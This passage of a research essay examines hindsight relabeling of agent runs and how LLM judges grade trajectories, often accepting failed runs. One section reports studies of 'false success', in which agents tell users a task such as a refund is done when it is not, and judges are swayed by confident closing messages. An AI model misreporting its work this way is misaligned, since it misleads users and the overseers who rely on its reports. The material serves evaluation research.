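| 85% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% | 27% | 73% |
| 85% | 25% | 85% | 5% | 95% |

The list excludes goals such as "take exactly these steps", which would fit any run. It also allows behaviour to count as inconsistent. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers agents that care only about the final state. If no two final states are equally valuable, an agent that chooses A over B on one occasion and B over A on another can't be acting optimally both times. Detecting this inconsistency takes more than one run, because a single run that ends at C always fits the goal C if C is on the list. If the true goal is missing from the list, the judge will get it wrong.

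The competence estimate lets the judge allow for failure. At 100% competence, the judge always infers that the agent's goal was C, whatever its prior. At 70%, it can give weight to the possibility that the agent had a different goal. At 25%, the agent does no better than chance, so the run gives no information about its goal and the judge should keep its prior.

The prior determines which failure is most plausible. If all four goals are equally likely beforehand, C is the most probable goal whenever the agent is better than chance. A judge that picks the most probable goal and grades the run against it would therefore record a success every time, even if it estimated the agent's competence accurately. To infer that the agent tried for B and failed, the judge would need a reason to expect B, such as knowing that most users ask for it.

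The judge has to estimate the agent's competence from other evidence, such as runs in which the agent's command is known. If it uses this run alone, the best fit is again a perfectly competent agent that wanted C.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this kind of inference can work on failed runs. In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It gets stuck because it uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without realizing that it needs to collect two other keys first. The paper's method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

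Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method infers an agent's goal by simulating how an agent with limited foresight would pursue each goal on a list. The simulated agent searches for a plan up to a random limit, follows the partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The method tracks many combinations of goal and plan, giving more weight to those that predict what the real agent does next. An agent that wanted a blue gem but planned only a little way ahead might well waste a key it needed to reach the gem, so this mistake is evidence about its goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report high accuracy in many settings, often with far less computation than an earlier Bayesian method. They point out that rival methods that assume goals are always achievable cannot infer the goal after an irreversible failure.

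This success depends on a good model of how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they include a view about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and errors. Those assumptions may work poorly for an agent that makes unfamiliar mistakes.

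The judge also needs to know what the agent believed. An agent that wanted A might have gone right because it thought A was there. *Policy Alignment* describes an older result by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that even a perfectly rational agent's probabilities can be traded off against its utilities without changing any of its decisions. The record of a run can show what the agent had observed before it turned right, but the judge still has to assume something about how the agent interpreted those observations.

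## Language models that name the task and then grade the run

When HER relabels a run with its final state, the new goal always fits, because the program takes the goal directly from that state. A task written in words may not fit, because a language model has to infer what the agent did and can get this wrong, as it did with the tomato that never went into the fridge. Some systems therefore have a model grade the run against its new task afterward. This grade mostly measures whether the description fits the run, rather than how well the agent performed.

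### How NNetNav labels a run

Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, built a complete system of this kind to train agents to use websites without human demonstrations. One language model fills four roles, with a different prompt for each:

1. The explorer operates a website without an instruction. Its prompt describes a kind of person and asks for a simulation of a task that such a person might perform.
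2. The summarizer compares the page before and after each action, and describes the change in one or two sentences.
3. The labeler reads these descriptions and writes an instruction that the agent could have been following.
4. The grader reads the instruction and the same descriptions. It returns 1 if they match well enough and 0 if they don't.

NNetNav applies the labeler and grader after every fourth action, up to a limit of 40 actions. If the grade is 0, it abandons the run and starts another. If the grade is 1, it saves the instruction and the steps so far as a training example, and the explorer continues. One run can therefore yield several examples, each covering more of the run than the one before.

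NNetNav stops runs early because complicated instructions usually break down into simpler ones. To comment on an issue in a software project, for example, an agent first has to find the project. If no sensible instruction fits the first few steps, the run is unlikely to become a useful example later. Unlike the automatic reward in HER, the grader does reject runs. In a smaller experiment, NNetNav pruned over 60% of runs after 16 actions on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites that researchers host themselves. On a set of simpler artificial web pages, it pruned 65% after 4 actions, because those first actions had failed to execute.

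The explorer wanders, so its steps may carry out the labeler's instruction poorly. NNetNav returns to each recorded page, asks the model what to do there given the instruction, and uses the answer as the action to learn. For its main dataset, it also makes two new attempts at each instruction and keeps whichever of the three runs the grader rates best. The training example can therefore differ considerably from the run the labeler read.

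Murty and colleagues start from runs because instructions that a model invents in advance are often impossible to carry out. A model that has seen only a site's front page might write an instruction to delete a post that the agent cannot delete. It also can't write instructions about content deep inside the site, such as one developer's contributions to a project. Murty and colleagues call an instruction written for an existing run "feasible by definition", since the agent has already carried it out. This holds only if the instruction describes the run correctly, which is why NNetNav needs a grader.

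### One model in every role

Murty and colleagues ask the labeler to "guess the instruction the user gave", although no user gave one. Before it writes the instruction, they also tell it to think about how the run is a valid way to achieve it. This rules out that the agent was trying to do something else and failed, so the labeler is effectively the judge from the previous section that assumes 100% competence.

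The grader can still catch a bad label, but it has the same evidence as the labeler. Suppose an agent clicks "Add to cart" and the click does not register, but the summarizer writes that the item is now in the cart. The labeler then names the task "Add the item to the cart". The grader receives only the summary, not the page, so it returns 1.

Using the same model for both roles lets more wrong labels through if the grader tends to misread a run in the same way as the labeler. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the grader accepts 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. Then 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong. Now suppose the grader repeats the labeler's mistake on half of the wrong labels and always accepts those, while its acceptance rates for all other labels stay the same. Then 6.9% of the accepted labels are wrong.

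The pass mark is also fairly low. The grader scores each run from 1 to 5, and its prompt allows a 4 for minor errors or for a task that is more than 70% complete. NNetNav converts this score to 0 or 1, presumably counting a 4 as a pass. A run could then pass without completing its task, even though the labeler chose the task to fit the run.

A better grader would fix these problems, but its grades still wouldn't measure whether an agent does what people ask, because an accurate label fits the run whatever the agent was told to do. This does no harm in NNetNav, where the explorer has no commanded goal, but it would matter if someone used the same two prompts to evaluate agents that have one.

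### BAGEL and the early results

NNetNav developed from *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which was also built around a single model. BAGEL can start from a random run, for which a labeler writes an instruction. An agent then attempts that instruction, and the labeler writes a new one for the resulting run. This repeats for up to five rounds, until a filter accepts an instruction paired with its run.

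Every attempt after the first tests whether the agent can follow an instruction, because the agent has the instruction before it acts. But the filter grades the attempt against the next instruction, which the labeler writes after seeing what the agent did. If the agent misses its instruction, the labeler therefore replaces it with one that better fits what the agent did. This is a reasonable way to get an instruction and a trajectory that match, which is all BAGEL needs.

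BAGEL raised the average score of an agent built on Google's PaLM 2 from 46.8 to 61.0 on ten simple web tasks. NNetNav raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, slightly above the 14.1% that GPT-4 had scored without extra training. Current agents are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to what relabeling would add today. Comparisons within each experiment are more useful. In BAGEL, for example, labeling each run only once gave a score of 53.0, so more than half of the gain came from the repeated rounds.

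### Listing every goal the run reached

While NNetNav gives each stretch of a run a single instruction, Hindsight Supervised Learning, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, uses a labeler to list every goal the agent achieved. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, the labeler tracks where the agent is and what it is carrying. After each step, it checks for six kinds of goal, such as putting an object somewhere, with or without heating it first. It also labels successful runs, since the agent may achieve other goals on the way to the one it was given.

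This is closer to HER's test of whether a state satisfies a goal than to NNetNav's open-ended guess. A run may achieve none of the goals on a fixed list. The ALFWorld prompt then asks for a brief description of the agent's behaviour, but such a description would fit any run. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding runs that achieve no meaningful goal.

They also make two corrections, because many relabeled runs are roundabout and many of the goals are trivial. First, the labeling model marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and the agent does not learn to imitate the irrelevant ones. Second, the method draws some examples more often than others, in proportion to the weight

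w = (n / T)^α × n,

where n is the number of relevant actions, T is the total number of actions, and α is 0.8. The factor n favours longer tasks, and the fraction n/T penalizes wasted steps. An efficient run of 3 actions gets a weight of 3. A run with 12 relevant actions out of 30 gets 5.8, and one with 12 out of 12 gets 12.

Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter agent, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the labeler. The table shows success rates on commanded ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three training runs. "Preference training" means teaching the agent to favour expert runs over its own failures.

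| Training method | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Expert demonstrations and relabeled runs | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Preference training | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Preference training and relabeled runs | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Expert demonstrations and BAGEL data | 88.1% | 87.1% |

The gains were smaller where there were fewer goals to find. In a simulated online shop, where each run can achieve only one goal, relabeling raised the average score from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100.

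The large model was much better at naming tasks than at doing them. As the agent, it completed only 34% of tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones, but 90% of its labels were correct in the hand check. Li and colleagues expected this because a labeler can see what each action did, while an agent has to predict it. No separate grader checked the labels, so the incorrect 10% also went into the training data.

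The labels also reflect what the agent tends to do by accident. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because the agent rarely did it without being asked. An agent trained with 800 expert demonstrations succeeded at only about 55% of those tasks, but at all of the tasks that just required putting an object somewhere.

Li and colleagues note that their benchmarks treat every goal as equally valuable and safe. In real use, an agent might achieve something malicious or something the user doesn't want, and a labeler based only on what the run achieved would still turn that run into a demonstration. They suggest comparing the unintended goals with the user's instructions, which would make the labeling depend on the commanded goal again.

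### A judge from another model family

Ding's AgentHER starts with runs that failed their assigned tasks. It first drops runs with no useful results or with serious errors, such as invented observations. It then lists what each remaining run achieved. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini uses this list to write a new task and rates its confidence that the run accomplishes it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gives a second rating.

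AgentHER normally accepts the task only if both ratings reach a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 worked best. It tries up to three times for each run. The new task is also supposed to be about as complex as the original, which should rule out labels such as "open a web page".

Three annotators checked samples of the accepted labels. The table shows how many they found invalid on WebArena.

| Checks in use | Invalid labels among those accepted |
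|---|---|
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% |
| One model judging twice | 4.4% |
| Judges from two model families | 2.9% |

These results are consistent with the concern about using one model in both roles, but the samples were small. The last figure is about 4 bad labels out of 137, and the figure for one judge is about 10 out of 169, so chance could explain much of the difference. The confidence threshold has a much larger effect. The checks also throw away good labels, since the annotators judged 12 of 31 rejected labels to be valid.

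AgentHER's published algorithm can accept a label that its second judge, Qwen, never checked. If GPT-4o-mini's confidence in a label falls just short of the threshold, the algorithm keeps the label as a fallback without showing it to Qwen. It accepts the fallback if no later attempt passes both judges and the confidence was at least 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it can therefore accept an unchecked label that GPT-4o-mini rated at 0.45, even though it would reject one rated at 0.9 if Qwen disagreed. It's unclear how often this happens.

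In total, AgentHER found an acceptable new task for 71.5% of 3,000 failed WebArena runs. This isn't an error rate, because most of those labels were accurate. But it does mean that a judge working this way would record a success for most of the runs in which the agent had failed to do what it was told. (Judges that know the commanded task also accept some failed runs, but in their case this is a mistake.)

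### Rewriting the run, or running it again

AgentHER changes the task but not the recorded steps. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) let the model rewrite the steps as well. Their method, ECHO, saves the results as written directions that the agent can consult later, and does not retrain the agent.

In one example, an agent exploring a grid of rooms fails to pick up a grey key. ECHO writes a new goal, "Pick up the grey star", with three steps for reaching it. The agent had seen the star but never picked it up, so the new goal is one it didn't achieve, and the steps describe a run that never took place.

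Such directions could easily be wrong, so Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of them to follow. It reached the goal 34 times. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the directions, and in the other two the directions were impossible to follow. This tests the directions but provides little evidence about the quality of the runs they came from. A run in which the agent passed the star but failed at everything else would be just as good a basis for directions.

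When ECHO has two sets of directions for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short, unhelpful set could prevent better ones from replacing it. They consider this rare because the model can decline to propose any goal.

ECHO's average reward in the grid rooms was 80% higher than a basic agent's. On questions that required gathering information from simulated colleagues, ECHO needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the basic agent. But a simpler method, in which the model just writes notes on how it did, gave more accurate answers.

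BREW, the system that Kirtania and colleagues built to draw lessons from runs, gives the agent a second attempt at the new task. They sample equal numbers of passing and failing runs to start with, and report that about 66% are passing after relabeling. About half of the reruns succeed, which doesn't quite fit that figure. The passing share would be 75% if the second attempts replaced the failed runs, or 50% if they were added to the originals. The reported 66% and the success rate of one half are presumably both rough. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, they come from only about ten reruns.

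The rise to 66% comes from giving the agent tasks that resemble what it already tends to do, so it doesn't mean that the agent improved.

### What can still count as a failure

All of these systems can withhold a success, but for different reasons.

| System | What checks the label | When a run does not become a success |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav | The same model | The instruction doesn't fit the summaries of the run |
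| BAGEL | The same model | The filter accepts no pair within five rounds |
| Hindsight Supervised Learning | No separate check | The run reached no meaningful goal |
| AgentHER | Usually a model from another family | The run has no useful result or has serious errors, or no label is convincing enough |
| ECHO | No separate check | The model proposes no goal |
| BREW | A second attempt by the agent | The agent fails the new task |

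Some of these are failures of the agent. A run that reaches no goal on a sensible list is probably a bad run, and so is one full of invented observations. But a mismatch between label and run can mean that the labeler made a mistake. If the labeler described the run correctly on a second try, the same run would pass. A more capable labeler would therefore raise the pass rate even if the agents stayed the same.

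All of the systems can count a run as a success even if the agent missed the goal it was given. To catch the miss, a judge would have to settle on the goal before grading the run.

### Better agents and good runs

Researchers have tested whether relabeled runs help agents learn to do what people ask. On 200 held-out WebArena tasks, Ding's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen succeeded 17.8% of the time after training on successful runs alone, and 26.5% with relabeled failures added. Training on the same failures without relabeling gave 13.9%. In BREW, relabeling raised success from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks, with the same search method in each comparison. All of these tests set the task before the agent acted, so they don't measure whether the original runs were good.

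The same experiments don't measure the second claim, and some of their results count against it. When Li and colleagues trained with 800 expert demonstrations, adding relabeled runs raised success from 62.9% to 85.0% in familiar rooms and from 55.2% to 83.6% in new ones. Without the step that hides irrelevant actions, success fell to 62.9% and 58.2%, so almost all the benefit disappeared. The labels still named goals that the agent had usually achieved, but the runs contained so much pointless back-and-forth that copying them whole taught the agent very little.

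NNetNav provides some contrary evidence. In a small experiment, Murty and colleagues kept its instructions but replaced its runs with fresh attempts by the same large model. An agent trained on the fresh attempts succeeded at 6.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 7.2% for one trained on the original examples. The difference is small, but the original runs were apparently better training data, at least after NNetNav had revised their actions.

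Better performance after training is not strong evidence that the labels were right. When Ding labeled the failed runs with random tasks, the trained agent succeeded 20.4% of the time, much worse than with proper labels but still better than the 17.8% after training on successful runs alone. Some of what an agent learns from a run, such as how to operate a website, presumably doesn't depend much on the stated task.

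The share of failed runs that a labeler can turn into successes is also a poor guide to an agent's ability, because it can fall as the agent improves. Ding repeated the process, each time using the newly trained agent to collect more failures. After the first round, the agent succeeded at 26.5% of held-out tasks, and AgentHER accepted new labels for 68.4% of its failed runs. After the second round, the agent succeeded at 27.9%, but AgentHER accepted labels for only 66.0% of its failures. Ding's explanation is that a more capable agent fails in ways that are harder to relabel.

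## How often trajectory judges accept failed runs

Judges that know the agent's task still accept from a few percent to about 95% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task and which agent attempted it. It is less clear how many more failures judges accept when they have to guess the task, because the main experiment that hid the task did not measure this directly. The best remaining evidence is how often models can guess an instruction from a run.

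### Judges that know the task

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents built on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in office software. Six experts read the runs alongside their goals and recorded which had succeeded. On a sample labeled by two experts, their labels matched 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues then gave the same goals and runs to 12 language-model judges.

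None of the judges reached 70% precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. GPT-4o with a text outline of the final web page had the highest precision, 69.8%, and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. The grader from NNetNav had the lowest, 52.5%, so nearly half of the runs it accepted had failed. In this test it compared each run with the commanded goal rather than with an instruction written to fit the run.

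A judge's precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed, so it doesn't directly measure how many failures the judge accepts. Suppose 250 of 1,000 runs succeeded. A judge with GPT-4o's figures would accept 208 of them, along with 90 of the 750 failures. Failures would make up 30% of the runs it accepted, but the judge would have accepted only 12% of all failures. If 500 of the runs had succeeded and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would rise to 87%.

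Some mistakes came from believing the agent. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without a screenshot agreed. Deleting the agent's reasoning, as Lyu and colleagues do before they infer a task, would guard against this, but it wouldn't prevent every mistake. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

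Programs that check the result make different mistakes from judges. The benchmarks' own checkers had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One checker, whose reference answer was "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that contained it. Replacing a judge with a program can therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

Judges did better on phone tasks in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators labeled 931 runs across 59 apps, and 53% of the runs had succeeded. Six judging methods, each tested with five models, agreed with the annotators on 76–91% of runs. Agreement was highest with a simple prompt that gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots.

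When the six methods, all using GPT-5-mini, voted on each run, requiring more votes for success reduced false acceptance. Requiring three votes gave a precision of 90.0% and accepted 93.3% of successful runs, which works out to about 12% of failed runs accepted. Requiring five votes reduced that to about 4%, but accepted only 67.4% of successful runs.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Among runs that at least four of five methods judged wrongly, Wang and colleagues found 18 false acceptances and 30 false rejections with GPT-5-mini, compared with 71 false acceptances and 7 false rejections with Qwen2.5-VL. Even though it was given the task, Qwen often accepted partly finished work or overlooked a condition in the instruction, such as a request for the "nearest" parking lot.

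### Stronger agents fail more convincingly

A judge's error rate also depends on the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) reanalyzed 1,106 of the web runs that Lù and colleagues had labeled, along with the verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators. Li compared each agent's failures with other agents' failures on the same tasks. All 15 evaluators accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, more often, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. They accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the least successful, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. But with only four agents, this pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

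Li then tested the pattern on 35 coding agents, which used the same basic software with different models and settings. Each agent tried to fix 250 real problems reported on GitHub, and the projects' own tests determined whether its code worked. Three judges saw the problem report and the proposed code, but not the test results. The table shows how often the judges accepted code that had failed the tests.

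| Judge | Median across agents | Lowest for any agent | Highest for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% | 69.0% |

False acceptance again rose with the agent's success rate. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and this time the result was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). On the same problems, false acceptance was 21–26 points higher for the more successful half of the agents. The correlation was still 0.78 when Li excluded empty submissions, which are easy to reject. It was 0.94 among eight agents that used different software.

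Errors in the tests could explain some of this pattern. If the tests wrongly reject a few correct solutions, those solutions will make up a larger share of a strong agent's recorded failures, and a judge that accepts them will be right. Li treats the tests as an imperfect standard and notes that an independent human review of the code is still to come. It is also unclear whether easier tasks produce more convincing failures. Judges were more likely to accept a failed web run if another agent had solved the same task, but less likely to accept failed code if many other agents had solved the problem.

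These errors can make an upgrade look better than it is. After one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. With GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol as judges, it appeared to rise by 8.0 and 9.6 points. The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, so they were more reliable for large differences than for small ones. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, because the old error rates no longer applied.

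### When the agent claims success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer it has issued a refund when the database contains none. This category is narrower than failed runs in general because it excludes runs in which the agent admits it couldn't do the task.

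The first set of runs came from tau2-bench, where agents help simulated customers with flights, orders and phone service. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for claims such as "successfully" or admissions such as "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human review of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

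The second set came from AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent records whether it thinks it succeeded, and separate tests check whether it did. Advani used only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded a failure. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a result, it wrongly recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%).

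False success accounted for nearly half of tau2-bench failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in phone service, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Across models, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### What the judges could distinguish

Advani asked judges whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were, then turned each answer into a failure score. An answer of "completed" with 0.9 confidence became a score of 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.9.

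The results are AUROC scores, which measure how well a judge separates false successes from true ones. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the judge tends to give true successes the higher failure scores.

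On tau2-bench, five judges read roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones. Each judge used several prompts, three of which are in the table. The task specification included the customer's situation, the actions the agent should have taken and the criteria for success. Advani tested the specification with only three of the judges.

| Judge | Whole conversation | Last message removed | Task specification added |
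|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | — |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | — |

No judge scored above 0.640 with any prompt. Advani also tried a checklist, step-by-step instructions, and a version that removed everything the agent had said, but none helped much. With so few runs, each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

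Every version of the conversation contained the customer's requests, so none of these judges had to infer the task from the agent's actions alone. The full specification, which listed the correct actions, raised Claude's score from 0.576 to 0.632 but made no real difference to Llama's. The judges could have compared that list with the recorded actions, yet they still performed close to chance, so a missing goal is not their only weakness.

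Advani left out honest failures, which judges recognize more easily, so these scores do not mean that a judge accepts half of all failed runs. This omission probably explains much of the difference from the web and phone studies, which included every kind of failure.

### Hiding the task

The AppWorld test did hide the task in one version, where judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, without the apps' replies. A second version also showed them the task, and a third showed them the task and a hint that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change.

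Supplying the task did not consistently improve the judges' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 without the task, 0.289 with it, and 0.274 with both the task and the hint. Llama fell from 0.505 without the task to 0.384 with the hint. GPT-4o improved from 0.394 to 0.537 with the hint, the highest score for any judge on AppWorld.

But these scores measure something different from the ones on tau2-bench. The AppWorld test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures and included no true successes, so a correct judge would have answered "not completed" for all 200 runs. Its AUROC would then depend only on which failures it rejected with more confidence. A judge could correctly reject every run, with more confidence on the honest failures, and still score well below 0.5.

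The fall from 0.368 to 0.289 therefore means that Claude rated false successes as even more complete than honest failures when it could see the task. We can't tell from this how many false successes Claude accepted, or whether it would accept more if the task were hidden. Measuring that would require successful runs in the same test, or matched runs with and without a fault.

### Confident endings and long runs

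Advani argues that judges mistake signs of completion for completion. On tau2-bench, the sign is a confident closing message. Three judges gave failure scores 0.27–0.36 lower to runs with such messages than to runs in which the agent admitted failure. On AppWorld, where the judges saw no messages, Advani found that they treated longer and more complex sequences of calls as evidence of success.

The gap between messages is limited evidence that they mislead judges, because an admission of failure is a good reason to think that a run failed. In a better test, GPT-4o took failed runs in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing messages to claim success, leaving the recorded actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs, so the closing message alone can mislead a judge.

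Li found no such effect in coding. Using 100 problems and 21 agents, he randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's final message alongside its code. Seeing the message did not raise false acceptance for any of the three judges he analyzed. The message may have mattered less because judges could examine the code itself. The two studies also used different models, and newer judges may be less easily persuaded.

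The tau2-bench judges missed evidence that was present in the runs. Advani trained a simple classifier on word patterns, and it scored 0.83 on unseen tasks. Reviewing the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using Claude's ratings. Half of those flagged by the classifier were false alarms. However, the classifier learned from labeled runs in the same kinds of service, and its score fell to about 0.7 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks.

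### How often a model guesses the instruction

A judge that doesn't know the agent's instruction has to infer it from the run. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models do this, using recordings of people on websites and Android phones. The models saw the screens and actions and described what each person had wanted. The correct answer was the instruction the person had received beforehand.

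The model's description matched the instruction only if any reasonable way of completing one would also complete the other. "Buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" does not match "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh", because a later train would satisfy only the first. The researchers also checked whether the recorded run satisfied the model's description, regardless of the original instruction.

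| Recordings | Who described the goal | Matched the instruction | Run satisfied the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | GPT-4 | 44% | 86% |
| Websites | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 87% |
| Android | GPT-4 | 59% | 78% |
| Android | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 88% |

The descriptions fit the runs much more often than they matched the instructions. People had the same difficulty less often, matching 80% of the website instructions and 76% of the Android ones. In one recording, the instruction was to turn on WiFi, but it was already on, so the annotators saw someone open the settings and inferred that the person wanted to view them.

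All of these runs were supposed to have succeeded, so the study doesn't give a false acceptance rate. It does show how false acceptances could arise, since an agent can violate any condition missing from the inferred goal without the judge noticing. Suppose an agent is told to buy a ticket for the earliest train to Edinburgh and buys one for a later train. A judge that infers only that the user wanted a ticket to Edinburgh will record a success.

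In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) counted how many of these details models recovered. Their method summarizes each action and then infers the goal from the summaries, much as NNetNav does. On website recordings, the best version of a small Gemini model recovered about 75% of the facts in the instructions, and about 81% of the facts it wrote were correct. The summaries lost 16% of the original facts, and the inference step lost 18% of those that remained.

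A trajectory sometimes doesn't show what the task was. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone told to delete all emails from a particular sender when there are none. The person searches for the emails and stops. Nothing in the run shows that they intended to delete anything, so a more capable model would have no better evidence of the task.

Everyday phone use appears to be harder still. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) used logs from 90 people who had written down what they were doing when they switched apps. Commercial models from 2024 and earlier divided the logs into separate activities and described each one. Their descriptions had an average similarity of 0.17–0.32 to what people had written, where 1 means practically the same meaning. Smaller models trained on this kind of data scored 0.47–0.50. These scores are not percentages of correct guesses, and current models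 would probably do better.

A conversation contains more information about the user's purpose than a log of taps does. For its Economic Index of January 2026, a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic had Claude rate task success in about two million transcripts. A transcript normally includes the request, so Claude did not have to infer the whole task from its own answer. But the request can leave out why the person wanted the answer, and the conversation may end before they try to use it. These ratings are therefore better evidence that Claude answered the request than that the answer served the person's purpose.

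Inferring the agent's goal is much easier with a list of possible goals. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which the agent had to complete in order. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol received the subgoals and the full run. For each step, it labeled which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table shows how well its answers matched those of human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to yes and no answers.

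| Question about each step | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was almost as good as people at identifying the current subgoal, but it had only about nine to choose from in a typical task. It was also good at recognizing when a subgoal was complete. It was weakest at spotting impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. It labeled a subgoal impossible in 5.1% of cases, while human annotators did so in 15.3%.

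## Why actions that keep many goals reachable score well

A judge that isn't told an agent's goal can still estimate whether the agent's actions left that goal within reach. If the judge treats all goals as equally likely, it will usually score a move higher if it keeps many goals reachable, because such a move is less likely to have ruled out the right one. This advantage depends on how competent the judge estimates the agent to be and on the probability it assigns to each goal.

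### Scoring the first move

Suppose a judge sees only an agent's first move on the two-branch map, either left to the room (and then A) or right to the hall (and then B, C or D). It considers the four end states equally likely as goals, and it believes that an agent takes the correct branch for its goal with probability q. It scores the move by the probability that the agent can still reach its goal. (This is a worked example, not a measurement of any real judge.)

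If the agent went left, it can reach its goal only if the goal is A. An agent that wants A goes left with probability q, and an agent that wants B, C or D goes left by mistake with probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule then gives

score for left = q / (q + 3(1 − q)) = q / (3 − 2q).

If the agent went right, it can reach its goal unless the goal is A, so

score for right = 3q / (3q + (1 − q)) = 3q / (1 + 2q).

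| Judge's belief in the agent's competence, q | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 0.5, the judge can infer nothing about the goal from the move, so each move's score is the share of goals that remain reachable. At q = 1, the judge assumes the agent's move was correct, whichever way it went, and approves everything. Between these values, going right always scores higher than going left. If the judge passes moves that score at least 0.8, going right passes once q reaches 0.57, while going left passes only once q reaches 0.92.

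The judge's scores are accurate on average if agents choose the correct branch 75% of the time (q = 0.75) and their goals are evenly spread. In that case, half of the agents that go left have ruled out their goal, compared with a tenth of those that go right. But the scores can be badly wrong about a particular agent. An agent commanded to reach A scores 0.5 for going left, the correct branch, and 0.9 for going right, which makes its task impossible. An agent that ignored its commands and always went right would also score 0.9 every time, although it would keep its goal reachable only 75% of the time.

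This preference appears only if the judge assigns probability to several goals. Whenever q is above 0.5, a judge that considers only the most probable goal will pick A after a left turn and one of B, C and D after a right turn, so it will approve both moves, just as it passes every finished run.

### Looking for purpose in a finished run

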